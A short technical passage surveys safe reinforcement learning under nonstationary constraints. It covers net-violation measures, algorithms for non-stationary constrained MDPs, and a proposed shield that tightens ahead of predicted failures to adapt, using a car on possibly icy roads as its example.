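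"Violation" here means the net shortfall over all episodes, so a surplus in one episode can offset a shortfall in another. For example, a car with the earlier budget of 0.2 minutes per trip might make equally many winter and summer trips. If its expected cost is 0.4 minutes on every winter trip and zero on every summer trip, its long-run violation is zero. Ding and Lavaei justify this measure with supply chains and energy systems, where supply only has to match demand over time. They also mention collision avoidance as a motivation, although a later surplus cannot make up for a collision.

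An engineer is unlikely to know the total of all future changes. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, present a framework that does not require this knowledge. When the total change is known, their algorithms achieve zero constraint violation, but again only for expected totals.

Tomashevskiy found no method that treats the speed of adjustment as a safety constraint in its own right. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one. The method predicts when the system will be unable to adapt, then tightens the shield to keep the system out of states where being unable to adapt would be unsafe. A car using this method might slow down before a stretch of road that could be icy, while its brakes still work as the model predicts.
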